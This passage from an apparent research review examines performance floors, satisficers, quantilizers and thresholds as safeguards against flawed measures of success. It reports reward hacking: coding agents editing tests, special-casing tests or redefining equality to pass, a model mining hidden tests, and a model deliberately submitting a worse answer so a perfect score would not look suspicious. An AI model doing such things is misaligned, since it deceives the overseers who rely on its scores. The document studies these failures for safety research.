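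For example, let $k$ be 0.2. Suppose the measured score averages 50 over all the human plans, 70 over the top 10 per cent and 80 over the top 1 per cent. The guaranteed scores are then 49.8, 68 and 60, so the designers should choose from the top 10 per cent. The guarantee no longer holds if the unmeasured part can also add unlimited benefit. Some human plans might do hidden harm that the hidden benefits of others offset on average, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful plans while dropping the beneficial ones.

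Carey tested quantilizers in three games whose rewards left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward without falling, but it earned reward for leaning forward. The agents that maximised reward did badly on the true aim in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. Choosing from the top 1 per cent clearly beat simply imitating people with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

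One practical difficulty is that a quantilizer trained on recordings has only a sample of human behaviour, which it copies imperfectly. The robot's data contained 3,835 attempts, so the top 1 per cent was about 38 attempts.

Recent tests of similar methods have mostly used language models. Developers often use *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a scoring system picks the best. The chance that a particular answer appears among the $N$ is at most $N$ times its probability in a single sample, so best-of-100 has the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

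*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that stronger selection of this kind can first improve the true quality of answers and then reduce it. It proposes ways to tune the strength of selection to stop near the turning point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unusual for the model, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. Both papers support limits on how hard a system selects, but they are only indirect evidence about power-seeking, because picking an answer to a maths problem gives a model no opportunity to acquire resources.

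### Targets with an upper limit

Another design gives the agent a maximum as well as a minimum. One of Armstrong's readers proposed an agent whose goal is to keep the expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. An uncapped maximiser would exceed that range, so this agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong has explored the same idea under the name *doubly bounded satisficer*.

The upper limit bounds the probability of overproduction. The number of paperclips cannot be negative, so if its expected value is at most 11, the probability of making at least $N$ paperclips is at most $11/N$. For a million paperclips, that is about one in 90,000. An ordinary satisficer has no such limit. But the upper limit does not prevent an agent from using extreme methods to make exactly ten paperclips.

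Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his co-authors have turned two-sided targets into a planning algorithm. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, call the target an *aspiration*. With a single measure, it is a range for the expected total. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals that it can still achieve from each state and after each action.
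2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designers like.
3. If the target range lies outside what the candidate can achieve, the agent moves the range just far enough to fit, shrinking it if necessary. It then finds a second action that errs in the opposite direction.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the expected total back into the target range and make the candidate as likely as possible.
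5. It acts, observes the new state, works out a target range for the rest of the task, and repeats the process.

Suppose the van company wants an expected total of 55 to 65 deliveries. The candidate action can give an expected total of 20 to 50, so the agent lowers its target for that action to 40 to 50. A second action can give 70 to 90, so the agent raises its target for that one to 70 to 80. Choosing each action half the time gives an average between 55 and 65.

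Like a floor on average scores, the target can hide bad days, so Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variation small.

Their agent can avoid maximising more often than an ordinary satisficer. If the upper limit starts at the highest achievable total, the agent begins as a satisficer, but as it shrinks its targets, later upper limits can fall below the maximum.

Most of the additional safety could come from the free choice in the second step. Dima and colleagues propose two main safety criteria. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned or tried to. A system that controls every traffic light in a city has a high disordering potential even if it never uses that control. The other is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one it learned by watching people.

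They advise against simply minimising these measures, because the measures may have flaws of their own. Instead, the agent picks actions at random, with probabilities that favour the safer ones:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Big)$$

Here $g_j(a)$ is the action's score on safety criterion $j$ (lower is safer), $\alpha_j$ is that criterion's weight, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours safer actions.

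Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This argument is reasonable when nearly all adequate actions are harmless. Turner and Tadepalli warn of the opposite case, in which most adequate options involve gaining power. The safety criteria help here because they distinguish between options with the same expected utility, as a human base distribution does for a quantilizer.

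Aspirations can also limit over-insurance. Designers can set a target range for the probability of an event, for instance between 98 and 99.5 per cent for reaching a score of 40. An agent that pushed the probability to 99.99 per cent would then miss its target. Designers can also add a limit of 0.1 per cent on the probability that the agent interferes with the traffic lights, but as with penalties, they have to identify the harmful event in advance.

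The evidence that these agents work is still limited. The algorithm's guarantee requires a finite task in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, and a correct model of the probability of each action's results. The algorithm uses a single model, so it does not ensure that the agent meets the target across a set of plausible environments. In the published demonstration, an agent takes ten steps on a 5 by 5 grid. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which agents learned to meet a target for a single measure without starting from a complete model, but no agent in those experiments could reach its target by seizing resources or resisting shutdown.

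## Whether a floor protects against a flawed measure of success

An agent that aims for 55 to 65 deliveries can still be unsafe if its designers count deliveries badly. A performance floor deals with uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will snow. The van company's designers use the same score in every environment, so a floor doesn't correct a flaw in that score.

Let $V(\pi,e)$ still be the measured score, and let $U(\pi,e)$ be how well the policy does what the designers really want. If the score never overstates true performance by more than $b$, a policy that meets a strict floor satisfies

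$$U(\pi,e) \;\ge\; V(\pi,e) - b \;\ge\; t - b$$

This is useful when $b$ is small. When a policy exploits the measure, $b$ can be as large as the whole score.

Adding environments can even favour the exploit. Suppose the score counts parcels marked as delivered, and an engineer adds a policy called Marker, which leaves the vans in the depot and marks parcels as delivered anyway. Snow and bad maps do not affect it, so it scores 75 in all three environments. Fast, Balanced and Cautious mark only the parcels they deliver. Only Marker passes a floor of 50, because the best worst-case score among the other three is 45. Maximin and minimax regret also select Marker, the latter because Marker's largest regret is 25 and Balanced's is now 33. Expected utility maximisation selects Fast, which still averages 89. Guarding against bad environments can therefore make a flawed score more dangerous, because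 cheating may depend less on circumstances than honest work does.

Adding environments helps if the score is accurate in at least one of them. If customers sign for their parcels in one environment, Marker scores 0 there, so it fails any floor above 0. The minimax-regret guarantee for the mouse and the cheese also depends on the reward being correct in the levels that expose the wrong goal.

### Stopping short of the highest scores

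A threshold can also help by letting an agent stop before it reaches the scores where exploits are most common. Suppose the routing system considers 1,000 plans for the day. Five of them exploit the measure, and each of these scores 100 but delivers nothing. The other 995 don't exploit it. Of those, 100 score at least 80, including five that score 90, the highest score any of the 995 gets.

| How the system chooses | Honest plans it may choose | Exploits it may choose | Chance of an exploit |
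|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| At random among plans scoring 90 or more | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| At random among plans scoring 80 or more | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| At random among all plans | 995 | 5 | 0.5% |

If an honest plan's score equals its true performance, the system's average true performance is at least 76 with a threshold of 80, at least 45 with a threshold of 90, and at least 0 if it maximises the score.

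The protection requires both the modest threshold and the random choice. A system that accepts any plan that scores at least 80 but examines the highest-scoring plans first will still choose an exploit. So will a system that takes the cheapest acceptable plan, if marking parcels as delivered costs less than delivering them. A random choice does not help at a threshold of 91, because only the exploits pass. A quantilizer makes this kind of random choice among plans that people might produce.

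Even with a floor of 80, a system that faces the same odds every day for 30 days has a 77 per cent chance of choosing an exploit at least once. A more capable planner may also find more exploits. If it finds 100 instead of 5, half of the plans that score 80 or more are exploits.

The designers also have to know that 80 is a modest threshold and 90 is not, and they cannot tell this from the scores alone. They could check by inspecting the ten plans that score 90 or more, half of which are exploits.

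### Training language models to a target

Language models show a similar turning point. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second, proxy reward model on its judgements, and optimised against the proxy. The true score usually rises at first and then often falls, while the proxy score keeps rising, as Coste and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data reduce the problem.

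Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, turned this into a case for targets. They combined several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of the text, and looked for each one's *proxy point*, the score beyond which it stops being a useful guide. They then trained the language model to hit those points while staying close to the original model:

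$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, $\theta_i$ is its proxy point, and KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The algorithm gives each reward model a weight that rises while the score is below its target and falls once the score exceeds it. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this kept each reward model within the range where it was an effective proxy, and that the language model performed better on their evaluation.

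The KL term has a similar effect to the random choice among plans. Many models could hit the targets, some of them by cheating, and the algorithm favors the one closest to a model that rarely cheats.

Finding the proxy points is harder. To use this method as a comparison, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) first trained models to maximise the reward model without restraint, then plotted the results against the gold model to see where performance started to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that finds the targets during a single run. Both approaches need some trusted evaluation, and the first also needs a model that has already been trained past that point. This is acceptable for a chatbot in a laboratory, but not for a system that could do serious damage as a result.

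SITAlign, the method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, applies thresholds while a model is writing and needs no retraining. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each one. It then raises the probability of the tokens that lead to better answers:

$$\pi(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[\,Q_{\text{help}}(s,z) + \lambda\, Q_{\text{harmless}}(s,z)\,\big]\Big)$$

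Here $s$ is the text so far, $z$ is the next token, the two $Q$ terms are the estimates, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its original probabilities. Ideally, $\lambda$ is only as large as the harmlessness threshold requires, and zero if the model would meet the threshold without it. SITAlign approximates $\lambda$ to save time.

To show that it is sensible to treat harmlessness as a threshold, the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt with a small open model, Zephyr-7B-β. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether each one was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless.

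They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. With a threshold of −12, SITAlign increased by 22.3 per cent the rate at which GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful as the baseline model's. The weighted method was more harmless but less helpful. When humour replaced harmlessness, the gain was about 10 per cent. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, and beyond a certain point it hardly improved the attribute the threshold protected.

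These results show that thresholds can keep a model from giving up too much of one quality for another. They show much less about whether thresholds protect against flawed measures. SITAlign still maximises a helpfulness score, so it has the same incentive to exploit any flaw in that score, and the paper leaves the effect on overoptimisation to future research. The experiments would also miss any mistake that GPT-4 shares with the reward models, because GPT-4 judged the final answers.

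### Agents trained only on requirements

Designers can also train an agent on requirements alone, with no score to maximise. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) does this for robots by setting the ordinary reward to zero. Its algorithm adjusts the weight of each requirement, so engineers do not have to tune the weights by hand.

Thresholds can also express aims that a weighted score cannot, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed. Suppose a van has to spend at least 40 per cent of its time in each of two districts. If the designers assign a fixed reward to each hour in a district, the van scores highest by spending all its time where the reward is higher. If the rewards are equal, every split scores the same, including one that ignores a district. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead vary the weights over time and let the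 agent observe them, so a district becomes more valuable the longer the van neglects it.

But an agent trained on requirements may meet them in an unwanted way. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent had to navigate a simulated arena while obeying several constraints. It learned a trivial behaviour that satisfied all of them but failed the navigation task entirely. Once the researchers made success a constraint too, the agent completed the task and satisfied the other constraints. In another run, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The weight on that constraint grew without limit, and training collapsed. A floor used in training therefore has to include everything the designers care about and still be achievable.

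### Floors on several measures at once

If designers are unsure which measure is right, they can require the floor to hold for every plausible one. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of candidate reward functions, and $V_r$ a policy's score under reward function $r$. The requirement becomes

$$V_r(\pi,e) \ge t \quad \text{for every } e \in E \text{ and every } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

The candidates could come from inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. They treated the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. For example, a designer who has seen only grass and dirt may write a reward for crossing terrain quickly that does not mention lava. Many possible true rewards fit what the designer wrote, and some of them heavily penalize lava. An agent that plans for the worst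 of these rewards therefore avoids lava.

Suppose the 1,000 plans are also scored on a second measure, customers' confirmations, which exposes four of the five exploits and agrees with the original score on every honest plan. A random choice among plans that score at least 80 on both measures now picks an exploit only about 1 per cent of the time. But a system that maximises the lower of the two scores picks the one remaining exploit every time, so designers who add measures still have a reason to stop short of the maximum.

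Most research on language models has used several measures of success while still maximising. Coste and colleagues trained a group of reward models and optimised conservatively against the whole group, for instance by using the lowest score any member gave. With the usual RLHF training algorithm, this always reduced overoptimisation and did better than a single reward model. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes the problem to reward models that make bad predictions about unfamiliar answers, and looks for the language model that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model. The 2026 work on correlated proxies continues this approach by training against a set of plausible rewards.

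All three methods depend on at least one candidate being right where the others are wrong. Reward models that learn from the same human ratings may share mistakes. If the raters preferred confident answers to correct ones, every reward model will probably do so too, and taking the lowest score will not reveal the error. The measures also need comparable scales. If one of them gives every plan 50 extra points, a floor of 80 on that measure excludes almost no plans.

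### Passing the tests without doing the task

Software tests are a familiar performance floor. Each test runs a program on a particular input, and the program has to pass them all. Many coding agents can see the tests, and some can edit them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents cheat on tests they cannot pass honestly. They took short programming problems and real bugs from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench respectively, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the agents not to modify the tests and to prioritize the instructions over them, so any agent that passed had cheated.

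OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test called them and changed their answer accordingly. Some redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

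These tasks resemble the 1,000 plans with the threshold above 90, where every plan that passes is an exploit. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the temptation:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop and explain if a test is wrong | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | 92% | 1% |
| Letting the agent end the task by calling for a person | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% | 9% |
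| Hiding the tests | SWE-bench, both versions | 54% and 76% | Near zero |

Letting an agent call for a person works like an authorised shutdown that counts as a pass, because both give the agent an honest way to finish. This option cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 per cent but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance, but agents could still write programs that recognised particular tests. Letting agents try again after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent and honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

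Newer models still cheat. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 modified the tests in 21 per cent of its ImpossibleBench sessions, and in 68 per cent when it had memories of earlier, harmless sessions. For the more recent Claude Fable 5, the rate rose from 11 to 14 per cent. *CheatBench* (2026) extends such tests to mathematical research, office work and visual tasks, and finds that frontier models remain highly prone to cheating despite developers' substantial efforts to stop it. Hiding the tests may not prevent cheating. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests.

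Agents can also learn to cheat a simple pass mark during training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model as an auditor that questions other models to uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how alarming its findings were, then on a pass-or-fail basis for finding a behaviour they had planted. The auditor gamed both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to game. They also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Here, more environments did help, because an auditor that always reports a problem fails on a harmless model.

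The risk from a flawed measure of success depends on the model as well as on the measure. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for some, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to new problems much more readily. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

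### Doing whatever the grader rewards

An agent that edits a test may have learned one bad habit, or it may care about scoring well in general. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward-hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend, from *reward-seeking*, in which it works out what will be rewarded and acts on that. A game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, although it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking a test result, but does the work properly because it concludes the grader would notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

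That second model would pass an honest performance floor, and its scores would look exactly like those of a model that wanted to do the work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style, $f$:

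$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users prefer } f)$$

The gap is negative if a model follows its users and positive if it follows its grader. The users' and grader's preferences must conflict, because in early trials with only one preference, models often assumed that everyone else shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

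The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task |
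|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% |
| Late | 9% | 87% |

The late version is more honest than the early one when it predicts that honesty will benefit it. A designer who tested both versions only under those conditions, with a floor of 90 per cent on kept promises, would approve the late version and reject the early one.

These figures call for caution because they come from unfinished versions of o3, and the increase was weak or uncertain in two of the four main coding evaluations. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Because this was a course project on a different model, it is mainly evidence against the idea that such training always has this effect. The measurement seems sound, because it usually identified whom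 a model served when the researchers had deliberately trained it to serve one party. In a version of GPT-OSS that another group had trained to cheat, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a similar version of another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, which fits this mixed picture, but some models already adjust their scores with an observer in mind. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A company that rejected every plan scoring above 90, believing that no honest plan scores that high, would miss an exploit designed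 to score 85.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

An agent can meet a floor in every environment by doing whatever the grader rewards, because the grader's score determines whether the floor has been met. Suppose designers train coding agents in 100 environments and keep only those that pass in all of them, but the tests in three environments contain a mistake. This strict floor excludes an agent that always does what the designers intended, because it fails in those three, and keeps an agent that does whatever each grader rewards, because it passes in all 100. Ranking agents by average score also favours the second agent, but only by 1.00 to 0.97. A counting floor that requires passes in at least 95 environments accepts both.

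If the designers correct the three mistakes, both agents pass everywhere and the scores no longer distinguish them. Adding environments does not help, because an agent that pursues the reward itself has a goal that matches the reward in every level. It did help with the mouse that ran to the corner, because in a level with the cheese elsewhere, running to the corner no longer earns the reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

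A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a coding model can approach a task in three ways: honest work, with a starting weight of 1; a trick that works only in that environment, with a weight of 0.01; or working out what the grader rewards, with a weight of 0.0001. It chooses each with probability proportional to its weight. Honest work earns slightly less than full reward, and each round of training multiplies the other two weights by 1.01.

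With one environment and 1,000 rounds, both weights grow about 21,000-fold. The trick's weight reaches 210 and reward-seeking's reaches 2.1, so the model uses the trick about 99 per cent of the time. With ten environments and the same number of rounds, each trick's weight grows for only 100 rounds and reaches 0.027. Reward-seeking works in all ten environments, so its weight grows for all 1,000 rounds and again reaches 2.1. The model then uses reward-seeking about two-thirds of the time.

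The result depends on honest work earning less than full reward. If the designers set a floor that honest work can reach in every environment, and give no credit for exceeding it, neither the trick nor reward-seeking gains any weight. A floor that honest work cannot reach creates pressure towards reward-seeking, and a modest floor can remove that pressure. But a modest floor does not remove reward-seeking that a model has already learned, because a reward-seeking model will meet that floor too.

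## Who decides which environments are plausible, and what happens when the set is wrong

Even a floor that honest work can reach covers only the environments its designers thought to include. The van company's designers listed normal traffic, snow and a wrong map. Somebody had to decide to include a wrong map and leave out an earthquake.

Designers usually choose the set of plausible environments by asking experts what could happen, by including everything within some distance of a best estimate, or by including every model of the world whose probability exceeds a cut-off. All of these methods involve values as well as facts. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Similarly, how much evidence a designer needs before excluding an environment depends on how bad it would be to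 exclude it wrongly.

### Three ways to draw the set

Robust Decision Making relies mostly on experts, who use data and theory to limit each parameter to a plausible range. The experts have to choose where each range ends, and one who thinks an economic slump would be a disaster has reason to extend the range further than one who does not.

A model can also be wrong about things other than its parameters. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a classification by Warren Walker and colleagues that separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the input data, the equations, and which parts of the world to model at all. An analyst can be confident about one of these and very unsure about another. The van company might know the likely depth of snow but not how snow slows a van, or might forget that other companies' vans use the same roads. Varying the depth of snow in the model will not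 reveal either mistake.

Someone still has to choose how to measure distance from an estimate, even though this approach looks more objective. Suppose the company's estimate covers 200 equally important roads. On one possible day, the only change is that a bridge closes. On another, every road is 5 per cent slower. If distance means the average change per road, the bridge closure is 0.5 per cent away and the slow day is 5 per cent away, so a limit of 2 per cent includes only the bridge closure. If distance means the largest change on any road, the bridge closure is 100 per cent away and the slow day is still 5 per cent away, so a limit of 10 per cent includes only the slow day. The designers have to decide which kind of day matters more. They also depend on the estimate itself, which is why Sniedovich objected to info-gap theory's focus on the area around it.

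A probability cut-off requires a prior, and people often adopt floors to avoid needing one. It also ignores how bad each environment would be. Suppose a landslide has a probability of 0.001 and would cause a loss of 500 points, while a parking ban has a probability of 0.02 and would cause a loss of 3. A cut-off of 0.01 keeps the parking ban and drops the landslide. Similarly, the 99 per cent cut-off in the earlier four-model example dropped the only model that predicted a likely disaster. Designers could instead keep any environment whose probability multiplied by its loss exceeds 0.1, which keeps the landslide (0.5) and drops the ban (0.06). But they would then be using probabilities and utilities to choose the set, much as an expected utility maximiser would.

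Whoever chooses the set of environments may have an interest in the result. The company pays to prepare for every environment in the set, but if one is left out, pedestrians and customers suffer much of the harm. This is a good reason to give the final say to someone who does not benefit when the system passes, though that person may know less about vans.

### Environments that nobody thought of

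Philosophers and economists call it *unawareness* when a decision maker has not considered some relevant state of the world, action or outcome. Unawareness differs from assigning a low probability, because a designer can test for a possibility they consider unlikely, such as a wrong map, but not for one they have never thought of.

The guarantee of a strict floor therefore depends on a probability after all. If the real environment is on the list with probability $c$, and a policy passes in every listed environment, then

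$$P(\text{the policy reaches the floor}) \ge c$$

The floor gives no protection when something happens that nobody at the company had listed. Suppose this happened on 4 of the last 200 days. If the future resembles the past, Balanced will meet the floor on at least about 98 per cent of days, with no guarantee on the other 2 per cent.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss whether anyone can plan for such surprises. People cannot list what they have not thought of, but they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. The van company can expect more surprises in a new city than in one it has served for years, so it could leave a larger margin above the floor in the new city.

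Unawareness may not favour floors over expected utility. The philosopher Richard Bradley argued in 2017 that accommodating unawareness requires only trivial changes to the standard Bayesian rules for what to believe and choose at a given time. Mogensen and Thorstad found no clear evidence that researchers in the field rely on unawareness to justify robust satisficing as a decision rule. They mention one possible argument, that options good enough in all known scenarios are more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but they are not sure they endorse it.

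The argument is plausible when a policy does well because it depends on little. Cautious scores 45 in all three environments, perhaps because its vans drive slowly and carry paper directions, which might also help in a power cut. But Marker, the policy that leaves vans in the depot and marks parcels as delivered, also scores the same in all three, so steady scores are evidence of safety only if designers know why they are steady.

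The best practical response is probably to keep looking for environments missing from the set, as Robust Decision Making analysts do when they search for counterexamples. Robert Lempert and his colleagues accept that nobody can identify every relevant factor in advance. Their process reduces the number of surprises, but it can't show that none remain.

### When the set is too wide

Adding every imaginable environment creates a different problem. Suppose the designers add a bridge collapse in which Balanced scores 39 and Cautious scores 41. If the floor is 40, Balanced now fails and the company has to run Cautious, which scores 25 points lower in normal traffic. This happens however unlikely the collapse is. Mogensen and Thorstad complained that some rules let a single extreme prior settle the choice, and a strict floor similarly lets any single environment rule out an option.

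Enough vetoes will rule out every option. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a similar problem with a rule that permits a policy only if it is best under every prior the evidence allows. In the carbon-tax study, this rule would presumably forbid all three policies, because for each one there is a prior under which another policy is better.

Suppose the designers include an ice storm instead of the bridge collapse. Fast scores 35 in the storm, Balanced 10 and Cautious 30, so no policy meets a floor of 40. The system then needs a fallback rule, which becomes its real objective. In the table, the ice storm has an assumed probability of 0.01, which is subtracted from the probability of normal traffic.

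| Fallback | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | Fast | It averages about 88, against 66 for Balanced and 45 for Cautious |
| Count the environments in which each policy passes | Balanced or Cautious | Each passes in three of the four |
| Minimise the largest regret | Balanced | Its largest regret is 30, against 45 for Fast and 55 for Cautious |
| Ignore the ice storm, then maximise expected utility among the policies that pass | Balanced | It has a higher average than Cautious |
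| Maximise the worst score | Cautious | Its worst score is 30 |
| Stop and call a person | None of the three | No policy meets the floor |

The designers adopted the floor to exclude Fast. If they fall back on expected utility, an ice storm that happens one day in a hundred makes Fast the choice on the other ninety-nine days too. An engineer who prefers Fast could get the same result by adding any environment in which every option fails.

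Stopping is the safest fallback when a delay does little harm, but a van can't simply stop on a motorway, and a company will soon change a rule that stops all its deliveries. It is often better to lower the floor only in environments where no policy can reach it. With a floor of 30 in the ice storm and 40 elsewhere, only Cautious passes. With a floor of 10 in the storm, Balanced passes too. Fast fails in both cases because it scores 0 with a wrong map, so lowering the floor for the storm doesn't remove the protection against other failures.

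This approach requires the designers to know what is achievable in an ice storm, the same problem that made regret hard to estimate. It also allows a bad result in the storm. If 10 points means drivers may die, the designers need the option of keeping the vans in the depot, as they did for the landslide.

### Why a wide, high floor requires a capable agent

Widening the set can also change which kinds of agents can pass. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model describes which things affect which, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

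Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Take again the van that scores 100 if it crosses a bridge, 0 if the bridge is closed, and 80 on a longer road. It should cross as long as the probability of closure is below 0.2. An observer who does not know that probability, $p$, can find it by telling the agent that somebody will close the bridge with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. The observer raises $q$ until the agent switches to the longer road, which an optimal agent does when

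$$q + (1-q)\,p = 0.2$$

If the agent switches at $q = 1/9$, then $p$ is 0.1. The observer can then put ice on the roads and repeat the experiment. If the agent switches at a different $q$, ice affects closures, and the observer can calculate the size of the effect from the new $q$. Richens and Everitt show that enough experiments of this kind reveal the causal relations among all the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

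An observer learns less from an imperfect agent. If its regret can be as high as 5 points, the van may switch at any closure probability from 0.15 to 0.25. An observer who sees it switch at $q = 1/9$ can conclude only that $p$ is between about 0.04 and 0.16. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose policies with low regret.

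The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. A van's choice of road does not close the bridge.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single decision is always right.
- The agent copes with every mixture of *local* changes to the environment's variables. A local change alters one variable without reference to the others, such as closing the bridge whatever the weather.
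- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, in which some variable has no effect on average utility.

The agent also knows which change has occurred. This makes the conclusion stronger, because coping with changes it doesn't know about is at least as hard. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model.

The first assumption excludes most agents of interest, since robots and software agents change their surroundings as they work. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

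Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent can achieve goals with up to $n$ steps, and its probability of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with

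$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound is much less useful for rare accidents. If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate of an accident's probability can be off by about 0.015 when the true probability is only 0.01. An agent can therefore meet a demanding standard on ordinary goals without learning how often rare accidents happen. Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action need not learn anything about these probabilities.

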